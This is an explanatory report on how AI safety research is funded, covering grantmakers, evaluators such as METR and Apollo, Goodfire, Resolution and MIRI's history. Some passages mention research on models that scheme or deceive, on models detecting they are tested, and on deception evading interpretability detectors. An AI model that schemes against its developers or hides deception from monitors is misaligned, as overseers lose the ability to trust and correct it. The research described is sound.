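A funder has to read the proposal, check who the applicant is, write an agreement, send the money and collect a report, whether the grant is for $10,000 or $2 million. Larger grants get more scrutiny, but not in proportion to their size. If a $10,000 grant takes 10 hours of work and a $2 million grant takes 100, the funder gives away $1,000 per hour on the smaller grant and $20,000 per hour on the larger one. Coefficient's main AI fund made 189 grants in 2025, and would have had to make around 100,000 to give away the same amount at the average size of a BlueDot Rapid Grant, about $3,200.

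Grants to individuals can also be legally complex. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explains that some of the grants he was most excited about, including grants to individuals, had this problem. They took a disproportionate amount of time and created risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. He found himself limiting the grants he would consider to suit the centre's operations. This was one of several reasons he gave for leaving.

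Percentage fees do not solve the problem, because large grants have to subsidise small ones. Lightcone's 3% fee comes to $300 on a $10,000 grant and $60,000 on a $2 million one. Regranting saves time on finding and judging people, because the regrantor may already know them, but someone still has to do the legal checks. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its career-transition funding to BlueDot, along with a grant to support the work, which lets Coefficient make one large grant while BlueDot handles the small ones.

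Applicants also lose out when funders have too little attention to give them. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the programme, which funds many causes, turned down some great ideas because it could not evaluate them in enough depth.

### Shared offices and fellowships

Some arrangements give independent researchers part of what an employer would provide. Shared offices such as Constellation, which Redwood used to run, give them colleagues to talk to. BlueDot is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports science and technology, recently offered grants, typically of $30,000 to $100,000, and strongly preferred applicants who would work from its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin.

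Fellowships can provide an income and some supervision. Schmidt Sciences plans to take up to three fellows at its AI institute in 2027, paying $160,000 each, and lists alignment and interpretability among its priorities. BlueDot's Career Transition Grants include weekly progress updates and regular conversations with staff. This is less supervision than most jobs involve, but much more than a lump sum provides.

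MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, has tried to teach research taste, meaning the ability to tell which questions are worth pursuing. Two people who discussed this in *Dan Braun's Shortform* thought the results had been disappointing, partly because it is hard to tell whether anyone's taste has improved.

### Do grants discourage ambitious research?

Braun, who works on interpretability, started that discussion by complaining that jobs and funding are biased against ambitious research. By this he meant attempts to solve fundamental problems, such as explaining mathematically why neural networks learn what they do. Such projects rarely have good short-term milestones, so funders find them hard to judge. A researcher who has to apply again in three months has reason to choose a project that will produce a result by then.

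Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Coefficient, replied that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the previous year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes in 2025. Nadeau did not think this settled the matter and wanted to spend more. Ambitious researchers can therefore get money, but his figure does not separate out grants to people working alone.

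Braun agreed that ambitious work gets funded but still objected to the pay. He guessed that Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, could earn more than ten times as much by doing less ambitious work at an AI company. Grantmakers would struggle to close a gap that large. According to Manifund's *Find funding fast*, Leo Gao's small programme is for "unusual ambitious ideas" and had made ten grants of $10,000 each. At the rate Bloom lived on, each grant would last about ten weeks.

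Other people in the discussion questioned whether the field needs more ambition. One could not think of any ambitious direction that deserved stronger encouragement. Another argued that the typical safety researcher is probably new to the field and should start with something modest. Short grants may suit such people, since they can learn sooner from a narrow project whether they are good at research. Short grants are much less suitable for an experienced researcher with a difficult idea. A PhD can offer three to five years of nearly guaranteed funding and, with a hands-off supervisor, the freedom to try more than one risky project.

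## Can safety research pay for itself?

Safety researchers can reduce their need for grants by selling their work. AI companies pay outsiders to test new models, governments hire technical advisers, and other businesses buy software that monitors the AI agents they use. An organisation can usually spend this earned income as it likes once it has done the job.

Venture capital is investment rather than income. An investor buys a share of a young company, hoping to sell it later for much more. The company gets money before it has many customers, and in return it has to grow. Each source of money suits some research better than others.

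| Who pays | What they want | Research this can support | Research it rarely supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Evidence about their own models | Tests for particular dangers | Work that could harm the customer's business |
| Governments | Expertise their staff lack | Test methods and technical advice | Questions no agency has asked |
| Other businesses | AI agents that do not make costly mistakes | Monitoring and debugging tools | Dangers that only future models will pose |
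| Venture investors | A share that rises in value | Several years of work towards a product | Findings the company would have to give away |

### Findings that nobody buys

A published safety finding is what economists call a public good. Anyone can use it without paying, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Suppose a reliable way to catch deceptive models would cost $10 million to develop and would be worth $3 million to each of six AI companies. Together they would gain $18 million, but none would pay $10 million alone, and each would rather wait for the others to fund it. The public might gain far more than the companies, but it has no easy way to commission the research.

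Researchers can earn income from a safety method by keeping it secret and charging for it. Other researchers then cannot check it or build on it, and companies that do not pay cannot use it.

Safety research is easier to sell when it gives customers facts about their own business. A company about to release a model has good reason to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. No company has the same reason to buy a mathematical theory of how neural networks learn, or a study concluding that governments should ban its main product.

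### Testing models for the companies that make them

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either with money or by covering the cost of using its models. Some decline, and the payment never depends on the results.

Under the contracts, assessors need OpenAI's written approval before they publish, and anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR and Apollo Research, among others. Still, assessors would need its permission to publish even an embarrassing finding.

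AI companies also control the timetable. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but got only four and had to narrow the assessment, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Several evaluation groups have adopted a standard suggesting that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting nonprofit, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

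Some tests also cost more than the customer wants to spend. One tester told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that his team would have to buy details of undisclosed software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to check responsibly whether a model could exploit them. An AI company dismissed his concern and suggested having the model look for new flaws on the open internet.

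### METR's refusal to take payment

METR examines the same companies' models but does not charge for it. Its chief executive, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR would consider donations from AI company employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made by employees of the leading AI companies or at their direction, according to its *Why donate?* It earns a small part of its income from the European AI Office, which pays for technical advice on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

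METR refuses the companies' money and has still raised large sums. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A technical researcher costs $414,000 a year, so $71 million would support 50 of them for almost three and a half years.

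METR still depends on the companies in other ways. They let it use their models for free, including some unreleased ones, and METR has disclosed that this gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw that access, though it could not cut METR's pay. METR works from the Constellation shared office, which also hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people who worked on one of its evaluations have close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

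### Epoch AI and the FrontierMath benchmark

Epoch AI is partly funded by grants, but in 2024 it also sold work to OpenAI. It wanted to build FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems hard enough to challenge the best models. A good benchmark is useful to everyone who follows AI, so it is hard to find a single buyer. Epoch approached several potential funders before OpenAI paid for FrontierMath.

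According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and could see nearly all of the problems and solutions. Epoch could test any company's model on them and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid.

Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder. The public learned of the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, up from a previous best of 2.0%. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, and many of them did not know about OpenAI's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but people who read about the record in the first few weeks did not know that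 OpenAI had them.

Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu admitted that the organization had made mistakes. Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding before they take part, and to publish who sponsors a benchmark and who can see the data. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Epoch continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned a further set of even harder problems.

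### Governments as customers

A government agency can be a better customer for work that helps everyone, because it can pay on the public's behalf, but agencies have often bought narrower work. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The tests were to cover areas such as mathematics, reasoning and coding, and AI companies could choose whether to share their results with the institute.

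Scale's main business is providing training data for AI, so it could end up testing its own customers' models. It could also take on government work without depending on it. The US Defense Department had hired Scale the year before on a one-year contract to develop ways of testing language models. A small institute that relied on such contracts would have the same trouble keeping researchers as one that relied on short grants.

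### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. It began in 2023 under a fiscal sponsor and relied on grants, then became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) argued that demand for its work was growing quickly and that a nonprofit would struggle to meet it.

The new company has a separate team that builds products, starting with software to monitor AI coding agents. Monitoring software is easier to sell than research on scheming, because businesses that let agents change their code want to know when an agent does something it shouldn't. The investors who paid for the product team include Macroscopic Ventures, which is also one of the larger donors to AI safety. Apollo expects philanthropy to keep paying for part of its research and its governance work.

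Donors had paid for Apollo's earlier work through a charity, so the company had to buy the intellectual property from the nonprofit, at a price set by an outside firm. The nonprofit will spend its remaining funds on its original mission.

A public benefit corporation's directors must balance profit against its stated purpose, but outsiders usually cannot sue them for getting the balance wrong. Apollo therefore reserved two of an eventual six board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission first. The board had three seats when Kokotajlo took one, so the other two directors could outvote him.

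Luthien, another safety group that is becoming a public benefit corporation, has created a similar seat but set no deadline for filling it. Its founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes, which protects the mission as long as the founders care about it.

Apollo has continued its earlier work on scheming since taking the investment. By May it had opened a San Francisco office and was hiring people to study both scheming and monitoring. In November OpenAI agreed to let Apollo examine unreleased models and training data to see whether the models might covertly work against their developers.

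Apollo also argues that evaluators should work inside AI companies while models are still in training. It points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier. This is a good argument, but Apollo now has a commercial interest in people accepting it. Less than a year is also too short to tell how investors will behave, since they seldom expect a return that soon.

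### Goodfire and the pressure to grow

Goodfire has sold only interpretability from the start. It raised $7 million in August 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. The total, $207 million, is enough to employ 500 technical researchers for a year at the cost worked out earlier.

Goodfire's last funding round valued it at $1.25 billion. Suppose its investors hope to triple their money, and that a buyer would pay ten times the company's annual sales. Goodfire would then need sales of $375 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025. It is unlikely to reach that by selling safety research to a handful of AI companies, so it needs customers who want its tools for other purposes.

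In 2024 Goodfire described itself as building tools that help developers understand AI systems. By 2026 it was also working with the Mayo Clinic, a hospital group, and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre. According to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the company identified a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by examining a biological model made by another partner, Prima Mente. It had also begun investing more in what it calls intentional design, which includes using interpretability to control what a model learns during training. In one project this halved how often a language model made things up.

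Longterm Wiki's *Goodfire* reports that some safety researchers worry about this change. Interpretability could provide an independent check on a model, for example by detecting signs of deception inside it. If a developer trains the model until the detector finds nothing, the model may have become honest, or it may have learned to deceive in a way the detector misses. Goodfire believes that training with these tools will make models easier to control. The researchers and Goodfire could both be right about different uses of the tools.

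Goodfire has kept publishing research. In June 2026 it released work on detecting when a model realises it is being tested, which is clearly useful for safety, and on why larger models learn more, which is basic science. It also released a method for predicting what a model will learn from its training data. A developer could use this method to remove dangerous behaviour or make a better product.

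### Can companies grow faster and pay more?

Supporters of for-profit safety work say companies can grow without waiting for donors and can pay researchers more. Vals AI, a for-profit firm that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and raised $40 million in August. But METR, a nonprofit, raised more than that from donors in six months and advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", though it cannot offer shares as a company can.

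The advantage of being a company was probably greater when donors had less to give. Barnes wrote in her earlier appeal that fundraising limited METR's hiring because METR had to compete with AI companies' salaries. If donations fell again, Vals AI could still sell its tests, but METR would have to shrink or change its rules.

The argument against for-profit safety work is that customers will steer it. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare AI testers to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Andersen also earned millions from Enron in consulting fees, and it ignored signs of fraud. Research on financial audits has found that incentives like these bias the results in management's favour. An AI tester with one large customer could favour that customer without lying, by choosing a gentler test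 or leaving out an awkward question.

None of these four organisations has had a scandal on that scale, but customers have influenced all of them except perhaps METR. OpenAI's terms delayed Epoch's disclosure, and Apollo's customers gave it a reason to build monitoring software. Goodfire changed the most, and its work now includes improving models' performance. That is hard to separate from making them safer, because a model that invents fewer facts, for example, is both more trustworthy and more valuable as a product.

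Evaluators that refuse payment can still face objections. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* argues that evaluation has ended up helping the AI companies, naming METR as well as Apollo. A company can cite an outside test as a reason to trust its model, whether or not it paid the tester.

### Neolabs

Neolabs are research companies that pursue long-term breakthroughs and may put off selling anything. They are often founded by well-known scientists who have left large technology firms. Goodfire describes itself as a neolab. According to figures from *The Economist* cited in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026), founders started 29 neolabs in two years and raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

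The $23 billion is about 13 times what the main AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Safe Superintelligence alone has raised $8 billion. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024. Its only planned product is a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks, which the company promises to make safe. Another neolab, Thinking Machines Lab, raised $2 billion and has begun to sell a platform for customising models.

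Investors will pay for research that has no customers yet, but they expect it to lead to something very valuable. In Safe Superintelligence's case, that is the technology whose dangers safety researchers study. The company intends to advance AI capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so its $8 billion pays for both, and outsiders cannot tell how much goes to each. Only slightly more than half of the neolabs had published any code. If one of them found a way to make AI much safer, its investors might prefer to keep the method from competitors.

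### Will the White House accord create a market for audits?

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to have an independent auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. They have since agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

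The accord therefore gives evaluators some likely customers, but it is a weak basis for a market. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties, and does not say what an audit must test or who should do it. Each company can choose its auditor and negotiate the audit's scope. Better standards may come from elsewhere. AVERI, an institute that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, has defined four levels of assurance that an audit could provide, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

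The largest deal so far came 11 days before the accord. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation by people who work inside AI companies, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, that is at least $400 million a year combined. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. Accenture also promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools under a separate business relationship.

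On the day Anthropic announced its choice of Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate and take no payment that depends on their findings, the researchers said, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. A specialist firm with nothing else to sell would meet it, but would find it harder to survive losing a large customer after a critical report.

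OpenAI chose four specialists in November: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to internal models and staff. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Its work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Under METR's rules, donors will pay for its share of the work, even though OpenAI could easily afford it. Firms that sell similar assessments will have to compete with a respected nonprofit that charges nothing.

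Laws could create steadier demand. California passed two in September, one setting up a framework for independent verifiers and the other a register of AI auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, also provides for independent verifiers. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom helped draft the bill, wants the government to license the verifiers. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who depend on AI companies for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff".

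A licensed evaluator could still worry about its next contract if the company chose whom to hire. Koivula and Tlaie describe an older way of sharing the cost of inspection. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the TÜV safety inspection system. AI companies could similarly pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Anthropic says money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

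## Why could small institutes not use much more money?

An institute can have willing donors and still be unable to turn their money into research. The Singularity Institute, later MIRI, is the best-documented early case because a charity evaluator asked it in 2011 what it would do with more money.

### The Singularity Institute in 2011

Early in 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray and others from the institute. They told him that it spent about $500,000 a year and had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Both sides treated the figures as rough. "Everything else" in the table is the total minus the other items.

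| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme | $180,000 |
| Everything else | about $94,000 |
| **Total** | **about $500,000** |

The fellows programme brought people to live and work with the institute for a few months. They all got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month.

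Karnofsky asked the institute's staff whether much more funding would lead to much more activity. They said they had no immediate plans for more funding, though they could think of some uses for it. Vassar wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of confusing research on subjects such as diet, but he might do that outside the institute. The staff were considering better living and working space, and they liked to keep a small surplus in case they met someone they wanted to hire. Their one expensive idea was to build a safe advanced AI themselves. That could cost several million dollars a year, but they did not yet have the right theory or the right team to start.

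Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who now pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was already one of the institute's donors. When Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) spoke by phone that May, Tallinn agreed that the institute seemed to have enough money for its current work, but he thought it should be planning how to scale up the search for answers. He wanted it to build tools such as "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it started to behave unexpectedly.

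The institute therefore could not have used much more money in 2011, mainly because it had no plan for a larger research programme. It could, however, have raised salaries. Salamon's salary of $36,000 was low even then, and better pay might have attracted people who could not afford to work there.

### Karnofsky's criticism and Muehlhauser's reply

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute would do anything valuable with more money. In the 2011 interview he looked for evidence of unusual ability, such as patents or commercially viable inventions, and found little. He suggested that a team with real insight into AI should be able to sell something harmless along the way, such as translation software. The staff worried that publishing generally useful AI methods would speed up the technology they were trying to make safe, a worry that leaves an institute few ways to earn income from its research.

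Karnofsky set out his case in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. He argued, in part, that the institute's research had neglected the distinction between an AI that acts on its own and a "tool" that only gives advice, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. He thought much of the institute's theory might not matter if developers built tools. He had already tried an early version of this argument on Tallinn, who replied that a tool would not stay safe for long. Tallinn said anyone could turn it into an agent by writing a simple program that kept asking it for the best next step and carrying out the answer.

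Karnofsky's remaining objections were to the organisation itself. He saw few impressive achievements or endorsements, and a wide gap between the institute's enormous goal and its daily work. A theft of about $118,000, which the institute had disclosed in its 2009 tax filing, also worried him.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, accepted much of the criticism of the organisation but said it was already improving. He had introduced basics like a strategic plan and a donor database, and had found some of his ideas in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. None of this needed a large donation, but someone had to have the time and inclination to do it. He and Yudkowsky defended the research and did not think building tools would remove the danger.

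Muehlhauser could address the complaints about management by running the institute better. The disagreement about research was harder to resolve and mattered more to a donor. Even if the institute had found ten excellent applicants and an office for them, Karnofsky would have seen little room for more funding as long as he thought they would be working on the wrong problem.

### What MIRI did with larger sums

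The institute soon narrowed its work. In 2012 it moved its training in rational thinking into a separate nonprofit and sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. It renamed itself MIRI in 2013 and concentrated on mathematical research.

Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, which gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017 it granted MIRI another $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was two and a half times the institute's total spending in 2011.

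MIRI hired more researchers and engineers, and in 2017 began a new, mostly private line of research. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI's leaders wrote that this work had largely failed and that they no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. MIRI had used the money to test an idea with a bigger team, and then needed another idea for that team to work on.

In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, its largest donation up to then. The donor let MIRI spend at most $2.5 million of this a year until 2024, with the rest available in 2025. The donor evidently did not want MIRI to grow to match the gift straight away.

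In late 2025, MIRI held its first public fundraiser in six years, seeking $6 million. By then its priority was persuading governments and the public to stop the race to superintelligence. It had also parted with its agent foundations team, which studied the mathematics of how a mind can reason and pursue goals. MIRI could now spend several times its 2011 budget, but no longer mainly on mathematical research.

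### What slows an institute down

Few people are qualified to do this work without help. In 2011, Tallinn knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups, depending on how he counted, so an institute had few others to recruit from. The field is far larger now, but when Resolution launched in 2026, its founders still described a shortage of experienced researchers who could help start new organisations. They admitted that they might worsen the shortage by recruiting the same people. Higher pay can help one institute hire, but it helps the field only if it attracts people who would otherwise work outside it.

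Training programmes can supply beginners. MATS has moved to three cohorts a year, and its autumn 2026 cohort lasted about ten weeks. But someone who has just finished such a programme usually still needs a supervisor to find them a suitable problem, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and sometimes tell them to give up on an idea. Supervisors have limited time for this. Resolution's founders think researchers learn to judge which theorems to prove, or which experiments to run, through long experience and intensive mentoring. They do not currently plan to hire people who need much mentoring.

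Founders' limited time also restricts how much money a small institute can use. The same few people often raise money, choose projects and interview applicants. In 2011 Yudkowsky was turning his essays into two books while looking for contacts who might one day join a research team. If each new employee took 40 hours of a founder's time, including the hours spent on rejected applicants, hiring ten would take ten full working weeks. Resolution gives a handful of research directors substantial control over hiring in their own areas, so its chief, Geoffrey Irving, does not have to make every decision.

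Delegating is harder when nobody agrees what the work should be. Yudkowsky had once started creating a programming language called Flare, then decided it was the wrong problem. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the 2011 call with Tallinn. He found the institute's concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that he thought they would probably not apply to what actually happened. New researchers would have had to spend months working out what to study, and might each have reached a different conclusion.

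Resolution deals with this uncertainty by paying for several lines of research and accepting that all of them may fail. Its philosophy team began recruiting before it had settled on an agenda, and early employees will help write one, according to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. Senior researchers may like that freedom, but a beginner would probably find it difficult.

Finally, somebody has to run the accounts, find an office, arrange visas and check contracts. Neglecting this work can be expensive. The theft at the Singularity Institute took $118,000, almost a quarter of a year's spending. Resolution's founders also expect that AI companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with an outside institute unless it invests heavily in security. A large institute can spread that cost across many projects, but one with ten employees might need many of the same precautions.

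Money helps most with this last group of problems. An institute can hire a law firm or rent a bigger office within weeks, but it takes longer to develop an experienced supervisor.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose an institute has N staff and a share s of them can supervise. Each supervisor can train k newcomers a year. The institute can then add N × s × k people, so its staff the following year will be:

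N(1 + sk)

A hypothetical institute has ten staff. Three of them can supervise (s = 0.3), and each supervisor can train two newcomers a year (k = 2), so the institute can add six people and reach 16. If each person costs $300,000 a year, it will spend $4.8 million. If a donor gives it $20 million, $15.2 million will be unspent at the end of that year.

Growth in later years depends on how soon the newcomers can supervise others. If three in ten of them can do so after a year, the staff keeps growing by 60% a year. If none can, the original three supervisors keep adding six people a year.

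| Year | Staff if some newcomers become supervisors | Cost that year | Staff if none do | Cost that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | $4.8M | 16 | $4.8M |
| 2 | 26 | $7.7M | 22 | $6.6M |
| 3 | 41 | $12.3M | 28 | $8.4M |
| 4 | 66 | $19.7M | 34 | $10.2M |

The $20 million runs out about seven months into the third year in the faster case and lasts almost exactly three years in the slower one. The institute can use the whole gift either way, so a large balance after one year does not prove that the donor gave too much. But if the institute has grown at the faster rate, it will need almost another $20 million for its fourth year alone.

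Research will probably grow more slowly than the number of employees. Suppose an institute of ten people hires six more, and three of the existing staff supervise them. If each newcomer takes up a quarter of a supervisor's time and gets half as much done as an established colleague in the first year, the supervisors lose the equivalent of one and a half people's work and the newcomers add three. The institute then does only 15% more research that year, although its staff and costs have grown by 60%.

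The model fails when an institute can spend more without training each new person. It can hire a team that already has a leader, buy computing power, or regrant to researchers elsewhere. These options still take some attention from people who understand the research, but far less than training a beginner for a year.

### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution is a good test because Coefficient Giving describes the $160 million it gave Resolution as its largest AI safety grant ever. In its first year, the hypothetical institute would have spent only about 4% of Resolution's guaranteed $108 million.

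Resolution had a head start because it combined two existing groups. Its seven founders came from the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, the research group that Manifund's regrantors had supported. Other researchers from both groups joined them. They had already worked together. At the launch, the founders aimed for the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. An institute that started with ten people and grew by 60% a year would have only 26 after two years. It would have to double every year to reach 40.

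Hiring a ready-made team can ease the shortage of supervisors. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced that he was joining Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni to continue research in the spirit of MIRI's former team. Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant had worked at MIRI. Training five newcomers at the invented institute would have taken most of the supervisors' capacity for a year, but these five already knew the subject and each other. They plan to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later.

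Hiring them made Resolution larger but hardly added to the field, since all five already worked on such questions. The team also came with firm opinions. Gillen had worried that Resolution's efforts to automate research could improve AI capabilities. He now thinks it will probably avoid this, but he does not want people to take his team's arrival as an endorsement of everything else Resolution does. He also thinks that slowing the race to superintelligence generally matters more than technical safety research, including his own.

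Resolution advertised research positions in philosophy at $236,000 to $930,000 a year, depending on seniority. The top salary is almost twice what the whole Singularity Institute spent in a year around 2011. Even these salaries would not use up the grant quickly. Sixty researchers earning $346,000 each, the second-lowest level advertised, would cost $20.8 million a year before benefits, rent and computing. The guaranteed part of the grant would cover their pay for about five years.

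The rest of the plan therefore relies on the exceptions to the growth model. Resolution intends to spend heavily on computing, so that AI systems can do part of the research, and has set aside a small part of the guaranteed money for regranting. If Resolution runs into the limits that held back earlier institutes, Coefficient can keep some of the conditional $52 million for other projects.

Coefficient funds less established teams in smaller steps. Astral Codex Ten reports that Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, although exceptional teams with a strong record can get more. Coefficient also encourages existing grantees to think about how they could spend more, but accepts that not every organisation should grow.

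Resolution announced the grant only in July 2026, so it has had little time to show what it can do. An advertisement for operations staff, summarised on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, describes it as growing to more than 60 staff in six months, much faster than originally planned. The job pays $198,000 and involves building systems for hiring, reviewing research and working with outside groups. Simplify's *Resolution*, a page on a jobs site, put the staff at between 11 and 50 in November. Reaching 60 would be easy from 50 but would require more than fivefold growth from 11. The page also shows the staff shrinking by 11% over two years, which cannot be right for an organisation founded in 2026, so even its broad range may be unreliable.

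Coefficient is Resolution's only funder so far. The founders have raised the $100 million to $150 million they originally hoped for. They are preparing to raise at least ten times as much, or over $1 billion, if they can show that AI systems can carry out many useful investigations at once. Salaries could account for only a small part of that unless Resolution grew much larger than planned.

### The Mathematical AI Safety Institute

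The Mathematical AI Safety Institute is trying to grow faster than Resolution with much less money. It wants to develop precise ways to measure the risks of AI. Its co-founder Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in July 2026. He first announced that he would join OpenAI, but in September he founded the institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, according to Jackson in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

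The institute aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and expand to between 30 and 100 for September 2027. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, the first stage will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with people who develop advanced AI models.

The invented institute could not grow from 10 people to 30 in eight months. But mathematics professors have usually supervised students already, so s could be close to 1 here instead of 0.3. If each of the first ten could help two newcomers, the institute would reach 30. They would first have to learn enough about AI safety in one semester to guide other people, and even excellent supervisors of mathematics might not manage that.

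The institute also avoids competing for the few experienced safety researchers, because it recruits from outside the field. *Astral Codex Ten* recommended it to mathematicians who wonder what will be left for them as AI improves. Some will presumably find that they dislike the work or have little to contribute. A semester lets them and the institute find this out without a large commitment.

Money may limit the later stage more than the first. Coefficient has given the institute an initial $10 million, and the institute is still looking for other funders. At an invented $300,000 a year per person, 30 mathematicians would cost $4.5 million for half a year, which the grant could cover. A hundred would cost $15 million, so the institute's plan could cost more than it has raised. The Singularity Institute had the opposite problem in 2011, when it had more money than plans.

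The institute has yet to test the plan, as its first research semester begins in January 2027. If most visitors then return to their universities, it will have to train a new group for September. Its own staff might hardly grow, even if some visitors went on to supervise students in AI safety at their universities.

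## Is the field short of money, of grantmakers or of people to fund?

In 2026, staff at Coefficient Giving argued that the field had too few grantmakers, the people who find, assess and recommend grants, and that good projects were going unfunded as a result. Critics replied that several well-known organisations could obviously use more money, and that Coefficient had rejected most of the people who applied to become grantmakers.

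### The case for more grantmakers

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, wrote *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* in May 2026 to recruit for its AI teams. He expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hired one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money would usually go unspent for another year.

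Very few people work as AI safety grantmakers. Julian Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that there were 30 to 60 worldwide, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He had just left Coefficient after two and a half years as a grantmaker, but he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. The staff numbers in Manifund's funder bulletin add up to 109, but they presumably include people who manage teams or process payments.

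Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, or about $14 million per person. If half of them investigate grants, the average is nearly $30 million each, so Muehlhauser's lower figure is realistic. But a new grantmaker who directs $30 million adds less than that to the field, because others would have made some of the same grants in time. Coefficient would very probably have funded Resolution's $160 million without a new recruit, for example.

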